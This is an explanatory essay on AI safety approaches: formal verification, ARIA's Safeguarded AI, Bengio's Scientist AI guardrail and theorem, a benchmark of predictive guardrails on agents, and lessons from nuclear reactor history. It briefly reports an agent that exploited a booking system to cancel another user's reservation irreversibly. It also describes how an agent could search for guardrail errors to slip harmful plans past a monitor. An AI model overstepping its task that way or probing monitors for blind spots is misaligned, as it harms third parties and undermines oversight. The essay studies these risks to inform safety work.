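MIRI's researchers wanted a much deeper understanding of intelligence before anyone built AGI, so they looked for a theory of how a highly capable agent could reason reliably. They called this work agent foundations, and it was MIRI's main focus from 2013. The mathematics was mainly a way to become less confused about the problem, though people often assume that MIRI wanted a proof that a finished system was safe.

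The introduction to the research agenda, quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, sets out three problems: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein divided these problems into narrower topics.

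One problem is logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that an agent hasn't had time to work out. A sensible agent might give a 10% chance that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, though the answer is already fixed and ordinary probability theory treats it as known. Another is Vingean reflection, or how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The agent can't predict the successor's decisions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as capable. It therefore needs general reasons to trust the successor.

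MIRI kept the work formal because little was known about how anyone would build such systems. The results might therefore apply to many designs, but this left a large gap between the theory and any actual machine. An early reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could be developed before the capability itself. The reader had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

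From 2017 to 2020 MIRI concentrated on a different, engineering-heavy line of research, which its leaders later said had largely failed. In January, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and hoped governments would agree to halt work towards AI that is smarter than people. By December 2024, it considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless an international government effort suspended frontier AI research. It still supported some alignment research.

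MIRI's judgement covered the whole field, including work on current models, so it isn't a reason to prefer that work to agent foundations. The judgement was also about time, and some people close to MIRI disagreed with it. One reader of the January announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader compared them to nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether. The reader thought new concepts could bring sudden progress.

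So few attempts provide only weak evidence that the problem is too hard. But a theory has to be ready before the systems it is meant to guide are built, and AI capabilities have advanced very quickly since 2024.

### A checker between the AI and the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Bengio, describe guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that doesn't require a theory of the AI's mind. The approaches have three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Both depend on the world model being right.

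Suppose an AI drives a cart around a warehouse. The specification is that the cart must never be moving when it touches a person. According to the world model, the cart travels at up to v = 2 metres per second, takes up to r = 0.5 seconds to react, and brakes at b = 2 metres per second squared or better. People walk at up to u = 2 metres per second in any direction, and the sensors see everybody nearby. The cart then has to start braking when the nearest person is no closer than

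D = vr + v²/2b + u(r + v/b) = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 metres.

The verifier proves that a cart following this rule meets the specification, and it blocks any command that would break the rule, however the AI chose that command. It doesn't need to predict where people will walk, because the proof covers every path they could take below that speed. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend handling human behaviour this way because an accurate model of a person would be extremely complicated.

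*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes requiring AI systems, even neural networks that nobody understands, to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend. As with Scientist AI, a developer could add a checker for these proofs to a current model.

But the proof covers only the conditions in the model. If the floor is wet and braking drops to 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 8 metres to stop and may hit somebody, even though every step of the proof is still correct. The specification can also miss hazards. If it only forbids the cart from touching people, a cart that knocks a shelf onto a worker still complies.

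Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the first problem. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee for a year of continuous use is 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 42%. The real chance of a safe year may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always cause an accident, but the proof doesn't guarantee more than 42%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for shorter periods, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a simple backup controller if it is.

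They also argue that developers need theory as well as tests. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved this with good models and safety margins, which still could not rule out a collapse.

### What the critics say

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues in detail against the programme, using the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave the other 80%.

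Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that to prove a new DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good model, researchers would need detailed initial measurements. Someone who receives a proof about a machine also can't easily tell whether the actual machine matches the one the proof describes. In the warehouse, they would have to check that the particular cart's brakes haven't worn down.

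One reader replied that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make, since they mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. A machine could check orders against a list without simulating anybody. That reply is fair for the narrow version, but in the same paper Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would judge whether any given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection fully applies to that proposal.

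Steve Omohundro also replied, in the comments collected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agrees with most of the specific points, but says engineers should design systems that can be verified instead of trying to verify existing ones. His main aim is to protect software, hardware and cryptography against attacks by AI. Another commenter pointed out that it is far easier to prove that a program is safe from outside harm than to prove that it can't cause harm, because the second proof would have to cover every way its ordinary-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's computer.

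Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that proving safety has limits in theory as well as in practice, and that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are computationally intractable. Omohundro's reply answers this reasonably well, because a problem that is intractable in general can still be easy for systems designed with that problem in mind. The reply doesn't help with a system meant to handle any situation.

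Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises two other objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A network with billions of parameters is far too large for verification tools, and he thinks the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. The objection about size doesn't apply to a checker that examines only the AI's outputs, but the objection about the world model does. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that their method at least makes them explicit. For example, an inspector can find the braking figure in the cart's model and test it on a wet floor.

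### ARIA changes course

One test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan from early 2024 was to use frontier AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

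ARIA has since cancelled the programme's competition for teams that would have trained specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the competition into tools for writing and checking proofs.

It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, which share £22 million and focus on targets such as software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in 2027.

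Cybersecurity is a sensible choice, because a program is already a mathematical object and the gap between model and reality is smaller. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. But the new plan is less ambitious about AI itself. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its tools may protect a power grid from a dangerous AI without making the AI safer.

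### What cheap proofs change

In his 2024 reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. That forecast now looks too cautious, because during 2026 AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs for mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

This removes much of one old objection, that formal verification takes too much expert labour. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small program can check each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can be a few hundred lines long. Proofs are also harder to cheat on than tests, because code can pass every test and still fail in a case the tests left out.

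A mathematician, however, usually starts with an agreed statement to prove. To prove an AI system safe, people first have to decide what "safe" means and describe the part of the world the system will affect. Dickson expected AI to help much more with proving than with either of these tasks, and the mathematical results are not evidence against that expectation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 50% chance of finding the proof it needs, an 80% chance that its world model is good enough, and a 70% chance that its specification leaves out nothing important. If these are independent, the project succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 28%. If AI makes finding the proof certain, the probability doubles to 56%, but raising it further requires a better model or specification.

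Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise specifications and to find cases where two versions conflict. In the warehouse example, an AI might foresee that the shelf could fall. Ammann wants tools that bring such cases to people's attention, because as AI takes over the proving, trust will increasingly depend on specifications and assumptions that humans have to check. Checking these is much less work than checking all the code, but a mistake affects everything that follows.

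### Safe because it does too little

Leaving the cart parked trivially satisfies the warehouse specification. Similarly, researchers can already build AI that won't destroy the world, if something as limited as a pocket calculator counts. The difficulty is building a system that is both safe and capable enough to replace the dangerous systems people would otherwise use, or to protect against them.

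Each programme has some version of this problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence in its own judgement is ineffective, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. In the worked example, asking the human gains 4, so it stops being worthwhile if each interruption loses her more than that. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day can't ask about all of them. The cart has to brake whenever anyone comes within 5 metres, so in a crowded warehouse it would hardly move.

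Hatfield-Dodds thinks that verifiable software won't match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. If so, companies will keep using unverified systems for those tasks. Tegmark's answer, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, is to make it illegal to build AGI without at least a numerical upper bound on its risk, much as drug companies may not sell medicines without one. That would help only in countries that enforced the rule.

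The objection is weaker against modest uses. A DNA synthesiser that refuses to make a list of known pathogens is useful even if it offers no other protection, and so is a verified lock on the chips that run AI. But these safeguards work only where people install them. When a commenter said that a hostile AGI could build its own hidden infrastructure and ignore everyone else's, Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. He thinks some designs would guarantee lasting peace, but they require every AI in the world to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that infrastructure exists to be the most dangerous.

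## Could an AI that only predicts be the safe alternative?

A checker that approves or blocks an AI's actions needs an accurate model of the world, and nobody can write out a model of everything a general AI might affect. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would learn such a model from data and express it in ordinary language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and 15 co-authors published in July 2026, sets out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that answers each question with a probability and does nothing else. For example, it could estimate how likely a fraudster is to lie without having any reason to lie itself.

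### Turning claims into evidence

Current language models learn from text that mixes facts with opinions, requests and lies, and Bengio thinks they pick up human goals by imitating it. In the first stage of Scientist AI, software would convert this text into records of who said what. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record would state that the company made this claim on a particular date, which is true even if the product is dangerous. Only direct measurements, computed results and proved statements would enter the data as facts.

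The second stage, the Predictor, separately estimates whether the product really is safe. Developers would train it to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability reached by updating an initial estimate (the prior) on all the evidence. In an invented example, the prior probability that the product is safe is 50%, and the company would call it safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were not. The company's claim then raises the probability only to about 52%. If the product also passes a laboratory test that 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to about 91%.

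The Predictor's estimate Q(y | x) of how likely y is given x should come close to P₀(y | x, D), where D is the dataset and P₀ is a prior that would favour explanations with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for every statement in a language, so the network has to approximate it.

A second component, the Explainer, helps with hard questions. It suggests sets of unobserved facts that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor estimates how likely each fact is and averages over several sets. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might suggest a sketch of a proof. When the data contain a claim, the Explainer must always include the possibility that the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to judge whether claims are true, even in fields where nearly all the data are people's statements.

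Bengio and his co-authors expect the Predictor to rely on facts more than on imitation, because one fact can explain many statements. If a chemical has a property, for example, that explains why laboratories in different countries report it. But people who copy each other's mistakes also produce many matching statements, so the Predictor would have to identify which sources are independent. The authors treat this as an assumption that researchers should test on an actual system.

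### Training without a stake in the outcome

Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Suppose a Predictor publicly predicts that a bank will probably fail. Customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Scoring the forecast against this outcome would reward the Predictor for a failure it had helped to cause. Training could then favour Predictors that make their own predictions come true. The same could happen if developers released two versions and kept the one with the better record.

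Developers would therefore fix the dataset before training and score the Predictor only on how closely its predictions match the posterior for those data. They could add the bank's failure to the data for a later Predictor, as one more recorded event. Commercial pressure could still let the consequences of predictions influence the Predictor's development, for instance if a company kept developing whichever versions its customers liked best.

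The condition rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes, even good ones, because the reward would depend on the effects of the answers. If developers rewarded a Predictor for preventing wars, it might learn to lie about anything that could start one.

The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. It could estimate how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes a forecast of 5%, and how likely if it publishes 90%. Either forecast might prove accurate, since the first would reassure customers and the second would frighten them. A surrounding program would then choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

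The paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically, as a kind of symmetry. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right along a number line. It moves right with whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as this is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so requiring accuracy would not stop the Predictor from steering the counter.

Consequence-invariance requires the forecasts to have the same symmetry as the situation. If the Predictor announces a 70% chance of moving right at +3, it must announce a 70% chance of moving left at −3. It therefore cannot steer the counter to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to push right at both positions. It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete even in this simple case. It is also difficult, according to the paper, to check from a system's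 behaviour whether its training met the condition.

### When the guardrail blocks an answer

In the third stage, a surrounding program called the scaffold connects the Predictor to the world. The scaffold can pursue a goal people have given it, make plans and propose actions. Before it acts or releases an answer, it queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if it goes ahead and if it does not.

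Lu and Bengio describe a case where such a check might have helped. A user asked a personal agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, then removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. A good Predictor would probably have foreseen the cancellation. But the guardrail would have blocked it only if the designers had listed that kind of harm, and deciding which harms to list is a difficult ethical problem that the design leaves to people.

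The guardrail compares log-odds. For a probability p, these are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the guardrail calculates

rise = log-odds of harm if the system answers − log-odds of harm if it abstains.

The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. Suppose the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 if the system abstains and 1 in 1,000 if it answers. The log-odds are about −9.2 and −6.9, so the rise is about 2.3. The guardrail withholds the answer if α is 2 and releases it if α is 3.

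Log-odds suit rare catastrophes, because a tenfold increase counts as large even when the probability remains small. They can mislead for common harms. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 10% to 50% increases the log-odds by only about 2.2. A guardrail with a threshold of 2.25 would release that answer and block the one in the previous example, although the released answer adds far more expected harm. Designers would probably also want to limit the probability itself.

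The rule also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, which may be false for a system that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. And small increases in risk can add up across many answers. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.1, and the increases add, the total increase is 5. That raises the harm's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%, even though no single answer came near the threshold. The paper suggests giving the whole deployment a risk budget and dividing it among the answers.

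### What the theorem proves

Training produces a network that only approximates the posterior, and some errors could be dangerous. The paper counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The main theorem says that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

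If untrained networks are grouped by how well they happen to score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof is short, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. The authors expect R to be small because a serious harm would require many errors that fit together. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments in the harmful direction. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

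They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. In practice, a network's errors are often related. A network that treats agreement with a distressed user as harmless could make the same mistake at all 10,000 moments. If one untrained network in 1,000 had such a fault, R would be at least 1 in 1,000, whatever the result of the calculation with independent errors. They acknowledge in an appendix that the rarity argument can fail if dangerous errors lie in directions where a network can vary greatly with little effect on its score.

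The argument for a small C depends on consequence-invariance. If nothing in training depends on what the Predictor's answers cause, training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. It might still favour them by accident, for example if a feature that improves accuracy also tends to come with dangerous errors.

Nobody can calculate R or C for a real system. The paper suggests searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Untrained networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't learn much about the high-scoring groups by generating more networks at random.

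A simpler result doesn't depend on the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the exact posterior, and the guarded system would then be as safe as one that used the posterior itself. This result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough. The posterior must also be good enough at recognising hazards, which depends on the data.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only harm that comes from misalignment in the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does not establish any of the following:

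- that the Predictor will avoid honest, uncoordinated mistakes when it lacks data or computing power
- that people cannot misuse an honest Predictor
- that an agent built on top of the Predictor will be safe
- that several Predictors will be safe when they interact
- that the system can resist questions or data designed to deceive it
- that anyone can prepare the data as the design requires, since the paper gives requirements for this step and no finished method.

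The most serious omission is agents, because people want AI to act as well as predict. A proof about the Predictor is still useful to someone building an agent with the Predictor as a component, but the rest of the agent needs its own safety argument.

### Objections and replies

One old worry is that any capable system with a lasting goal will seek power. A system with the goal of predicting accurately might seek more computers or try to make the world easier to predict. The paper argues that neither would improve the Predictor's score, because training measures its fit to a fixed dataset. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out. This is a good answer to the claim that training would reward power-seeking, but a network could still develop goals that training did not reward. The paper's only argument against that possibility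 is that dangerous Predictors are rare.

A related problem is that the Predictor might contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the task of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". The authors think their design helps because the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor has to assign them probabilities consistent with its conclusion. An explanation that sounded good but did not support the answer would lose points in training. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, since the network may contain knowledge that it cannot express in words.

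The posterior might also come to include a hidden malicious agent as an explanation for the data. The paper's answer is that an honest Predictor would then assign a high probability to the harm such an agent might do, so the guardrail would become more cautious. That works if the Predictor reports the explanation faithfully, and the theorem is meant to show that it is unlikely to do otherwise.

The design also faces a philosophical objection, because people disagree about whether a statement such as "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Recording that somebody said it avoids the issue, since everyone can agree that the person said it. The proposal includes no promise that the Predictor will find moral truth, which is another reason for people to define the harms instead of asking the Predictor what is wrong.

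Companies want AI that runs experiments, uses tools and learns from the results, and a system that only predicts might lose to agents that do. The proposal would put these activities in the scaffold, where people can inspect the goals. The Predictor could learn how tools behave from records of past use, but not by trying things out and being rewarded when they worked, because that would bring back the pressure its training is meant to exclude. Companies now rely heavily on training by reward, so the alignment tax could be large.

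The last objection is that no computer can calculate the exact posterior, and any dataset is finite. The paper recommends wide safety margins and abstaining when the Predictor is very uncertain. Both are sensible, but they would make the system less useful in unfamiliar situations, where people would most want its advice.

### Predictive guardrails on current agents

Other researchers have already built guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), from a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology, tested the idea with four language models on digital office work and physical household jobs. The agents worked without predictions in one condition and could choose to consult a predictor in another. In the third, a gate checked proposed actions and sent risky ones back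 for revision.

For the digital tasks, the safety score measures how well an agent stayed within its permissions for tools, resources and information. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety: no predictions | Safety: optional | Safety: gate | Completion: no predictions | Completion: optional | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
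| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

On the digital tasks, the gate improved safety for all four agents, by 3 to 10 points, although two of them completed noticeably less of their work. Optional predictions made two agents slightly less safe. On the household tasks, the gate helped only Gemini, whose share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33%. GLM's share fell from 28% to 21%, and the other two agents' shares changed little. With the gate, the models processed about six times as much text on the digital tasks and three times as much on the household ones.

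The agents often ignored predictions when using them was optional. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor on the household tasks. On the digital tasks, agents that consulted it usually changed their next action, but rarely to a safer one.

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven predictors on recorded tasks. Several became much worse at spotting risks when they had to predict further ahead. Overall accuracy could hide this, because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all the risky ones.

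In another experiment, replacing the predictor's comments to Qwen with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score by a further 3.5 points, but the model completed much less of its work. With the predictions completely inverted, the safety score reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7, presumably because the gate blocked most of the harmless actions. So a better safety score does not prove that a guardrail detects dangerous actions, since the guardrail may only be keeping the model from doing its work.

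The predictors in this study were ordinary language models, and in the main comparison each agent used a copy of its own model to check itself. These models were not trained on records of who said what or to match a Bayesian posterior, so their poor foresight is weak evidence of how well Scientist AI would predict. The findings about cost and ignored warnings are more relevant, because Scientist AI would have to guard agents much like these.

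Better predictions might not be enough. Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor with a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where they could run each proposed action and see its effects. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the ordinary predictor. Checking one step correctly did not stop the agent from going wrong later. Scientist AI is supposed to estimate long-term harm as well as the next result, so it might do better, but it would have to predict well far enough ahead that current models become unreliable.

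### LawZero and the guardrail plan

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, LawZero started with US$30 million, and a grant from the Gates Foundation later brought its funding above US$35 million. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which hoped to grow to more than 200 staff.

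A much larger commitment followed on 16 September, when LawZero (2026) announced joint funding of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) adds that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and for computing in Canada, through a partnership with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure. That may become harder now that two governments have promised it several times what it had raised from donors.

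The amount of funding matters because the design does not start from a pretrained language model. Leading models cost so much to develop that even the full C$300 million might pay for little more than one attempt at a system of that size. Bengio and his co-authors suggest that researchers could also experiment with retraining a pretrained model on the new data and objective. This would be cheaper and could show whether the method makes a model more honest, but the result would not be the system the theorem describes.

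So far LawZero has published a theory of the Predictor but no experiments on a trained one. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first monitor other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions whose estimated risk is too high.

This way, a company could add an ideal safe design to its existing agent instead of replacing the agent. Because the Predictor is trained differently from an ordinary language model, it should also have different weaknesses. Lu and Bengio present it as one of several layers of protection, alongside limits on what the agent can access, independent checks and human approval.

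But the agent would still come from the current paradigm, with whatever goals its training gave it, and it might look for actions that the Predictor misjudges. Suppose the Predictor misses one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that tries 1,000 different harmful plans then has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the guardrail. The theorem doesn't protect against this, because it relies on the Predictor's errors having to fit together by accident, and an agent that searches for errors can choose the ones it needs. LawZero could reduce this risk by stopping an agent after a few blocked attempts and calling in a person, though this would interrupt some harmless work.

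## What does the history of nuclear energy show?

Scientist AI is still a theory, while today's language models have publicly documented faults. Nuclear engineers made a similarly uneven comparison in the 1950s, between the reactors they were building and better ones that existed only on paper. Since then, engineers have repaired a badly flawed type of reactor while it was in use and shown that a different type could shut itself down after a serious failure.

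In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases heat and more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. Operators control this chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. A coolant, usually water, carries the heat away.

### Rickover's memo

Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's programme to build nuclear submarines, complained in June 1953 that people making decisions about reactors faced conflicting claims on almost every issue. In *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors* (1953), he blamed this on a failure to distinguish "academic" reactors from "practical" ones.

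An academic reactor, which nobody is building, is simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build. It suits many purposes and needs little development, because most of its parts are already on sale. A practical reactor is under construction and behind schedule. It is large, heavy, complicated and very expensive, and it needs an immense amount of work on problems that look trivial, especially corrosion.

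Rickover thought decision-makers heard too much from the academic side. In his view, designers who have built nothing have more time to write reports, and they speak confidently because they have not yet run into the difficulties in their plans. He said people who build reactors "speak less and worry more".

This is a reason not to compare the known faults of current AI models with the intended properties of Scientist AI. People know about o3's covert actions and the attack on Hugging Face because the systems involved exist, whereas nobody can observe the faults of a Predictor that hasn't been built. A fair comparison would allow for the faults and delays that usually appear when a design is built. Plans for retrofits need the same allowance, since the methods that companies hope will align much stronger models are also partly undeveloped.

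But safety is on neither of Rickover's lists, and a design that turns out late, expensive and complicated can still be safer than its rival. Every practical reactor was also an academic one at first, so the memo is a reason to be more skeptical of claims about new designs, but not a reason to stop working on them.

### How light water became the standard

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both as the coolant and as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Atomic Insights' *Alvin Weinberg's liquid fuel reactors* traces the most common version, the pressurised-water reactor, to submarines. Rickover had favoured reactors cooled by liquid sodium, but the physicist Alvin Weinberg convinced the Navy that a pressurised-water reactor would be simpler and more compact. Weinberg later wrote that it was chosen for these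 qualities, not because it was cheap or inherently safer than other reactors.

The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), treats the dominance of light water reactors as a case of technological lock-in. When a technology improves the more people use it, an early lead can let it dominate the market even if a rival would have been better. Cowan argues that light water came to dominate largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily, although experts considered other technologies superior.

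Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost of a reactor falls by 10% each time the number built doubles. The first light-water reactor cost 100, so the sixteenth costs about 66. The first reactor of a new design would cost 80, and the design would remain cheaper than light water was when the same number had been built. A buyer who wants one reactor still chooses light water, because 66 is less than 80. If light water stays at 66, the first three reactors of the new design would cost about 23 more in total than three light-water reactors, and each one after that would cost less than light water. No single buyer has much reason to pay the extra 23, but a government might.

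*The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1985) found that American reactor costs were still increasing, so real reactors didn't follow such a neat curve. By then, light-water reactors probably owed their advantage more to trained engineers, suppliers and a familiar licensing process than to falling prices.

Availability also decided which reactor was built at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprints the findings of a Soviet commission. Planners had compared three designs, and the RBMK, a water-cooled reactor with a graphite moderator, came out worst on engineering and economic grounds. The responsible ministries approved a gas-cooled reactor in 1968 but switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to obtain.

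AI companies' investments tie them to the current paradigm in a similar way. This lock-in may be less of an obstacle to Scientist AI, because its Predictor is also a neural network and could use much of the same equipment. A design without neural networks would start much further behind.

### Weinberg's case for inherently safe reactors

Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory for many years, helped invent the type of reactor that came to dominate nuclear power and later argued for replacing it. New American reactor orders had already stopped when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *The Second Nuclear Era*, Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues (1984) asked whether a more forgiving kind of reactor could revive the industry.

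They did not think existing reactors were dangerous. By their estimate, changes after Three Mile Island had cut the chance of a core melting in a light-water reactor by a factor of three to six. But safety still depended on pumps, valves and operators responding properly in an emergency. Further improvements to light-water reactors tended to make them more complicated and expensive, whereas an inherently safe reactor would rely on simple features of its design.

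Their main candidate was PIUS, a Swedish design for which nobody had identified a sequence of events that would melt the core. They also liked small gas-cooled reactors. They recommended building a prototype of about 100 megawatts for roughly $500 million while the industry kept improving light-water reactors.

Weinberg and colleagues worried that people would take the recommendation as an admission that current reactors were unsafe. An AI company that funds research on a safer design faces the same problem. But the recommendation does not imply that current reactors are unsafe, because a reactor design can be safe enough for present use and still be a poor choice for a world with many more reactors.

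Nobody built PIUS, but China built a modular gas-cooled plant at Shidao Bay. Construction began in 2012, and commercial operation began in late 2023, several years behind schedule. Designers of light-water reactors also adopted some of the same thinking. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, can cool itself for three days after an accident without operators or outside power, using gravity and natural circulation. Ideas from the search for a safer reactor therefore reached the market mostly as improvements to the established light-water design.

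Weinberg himself became more impressed by how long many existing plants, particularly reactors, were lasting. In *New Life for Nuclear Power*, Weinberg (2003) still expected inherently safe technologies to develop, but thought gradual change would dominate in the short run. AI companies replace models far more often than utilities replace reactors, so they have more opportunities to change method if they want to.

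### A reactor that shut itself down

On 3 April 1986, engineers in Idaho tested inherent safety on a working reactor, Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II). The reactor used metal fuel, sat in a large pool of liquid sodium, and produced 62.5 megawatts of heat, about a fiftieth of the output of a Chernobyl reactor. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests, both of which began at full power.

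In one test, the operators switched off the pumps that pushed sodium through the core. In the other, they stopped the flow that carried heat away from the pool. Either failure would normally trigger a scram, an emergency shutdown in which control rods drop into the core, but the engineers had bypassed the usual scram signals for loss of flow. Both times the chain reaction died down anyway, and nothing was damaged.

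The mechanism was mainly thermal expansion. When the sodium gets hotter, the core and its supports expand, more neutrons escape, and fewer remain to split uranium. Engineers measure the effect as reactivity, which is zero when the chain reaction is steady, positive when it is growing and negative when it is dying down. Most neutrons appear the moment an atom splits, but the fragments release a small fraction, β, later, often after several seconds. Power rises slowly enough to control if reactivity is positive but below β, but it can multiply within a fraction of a second if reactivity is above β.

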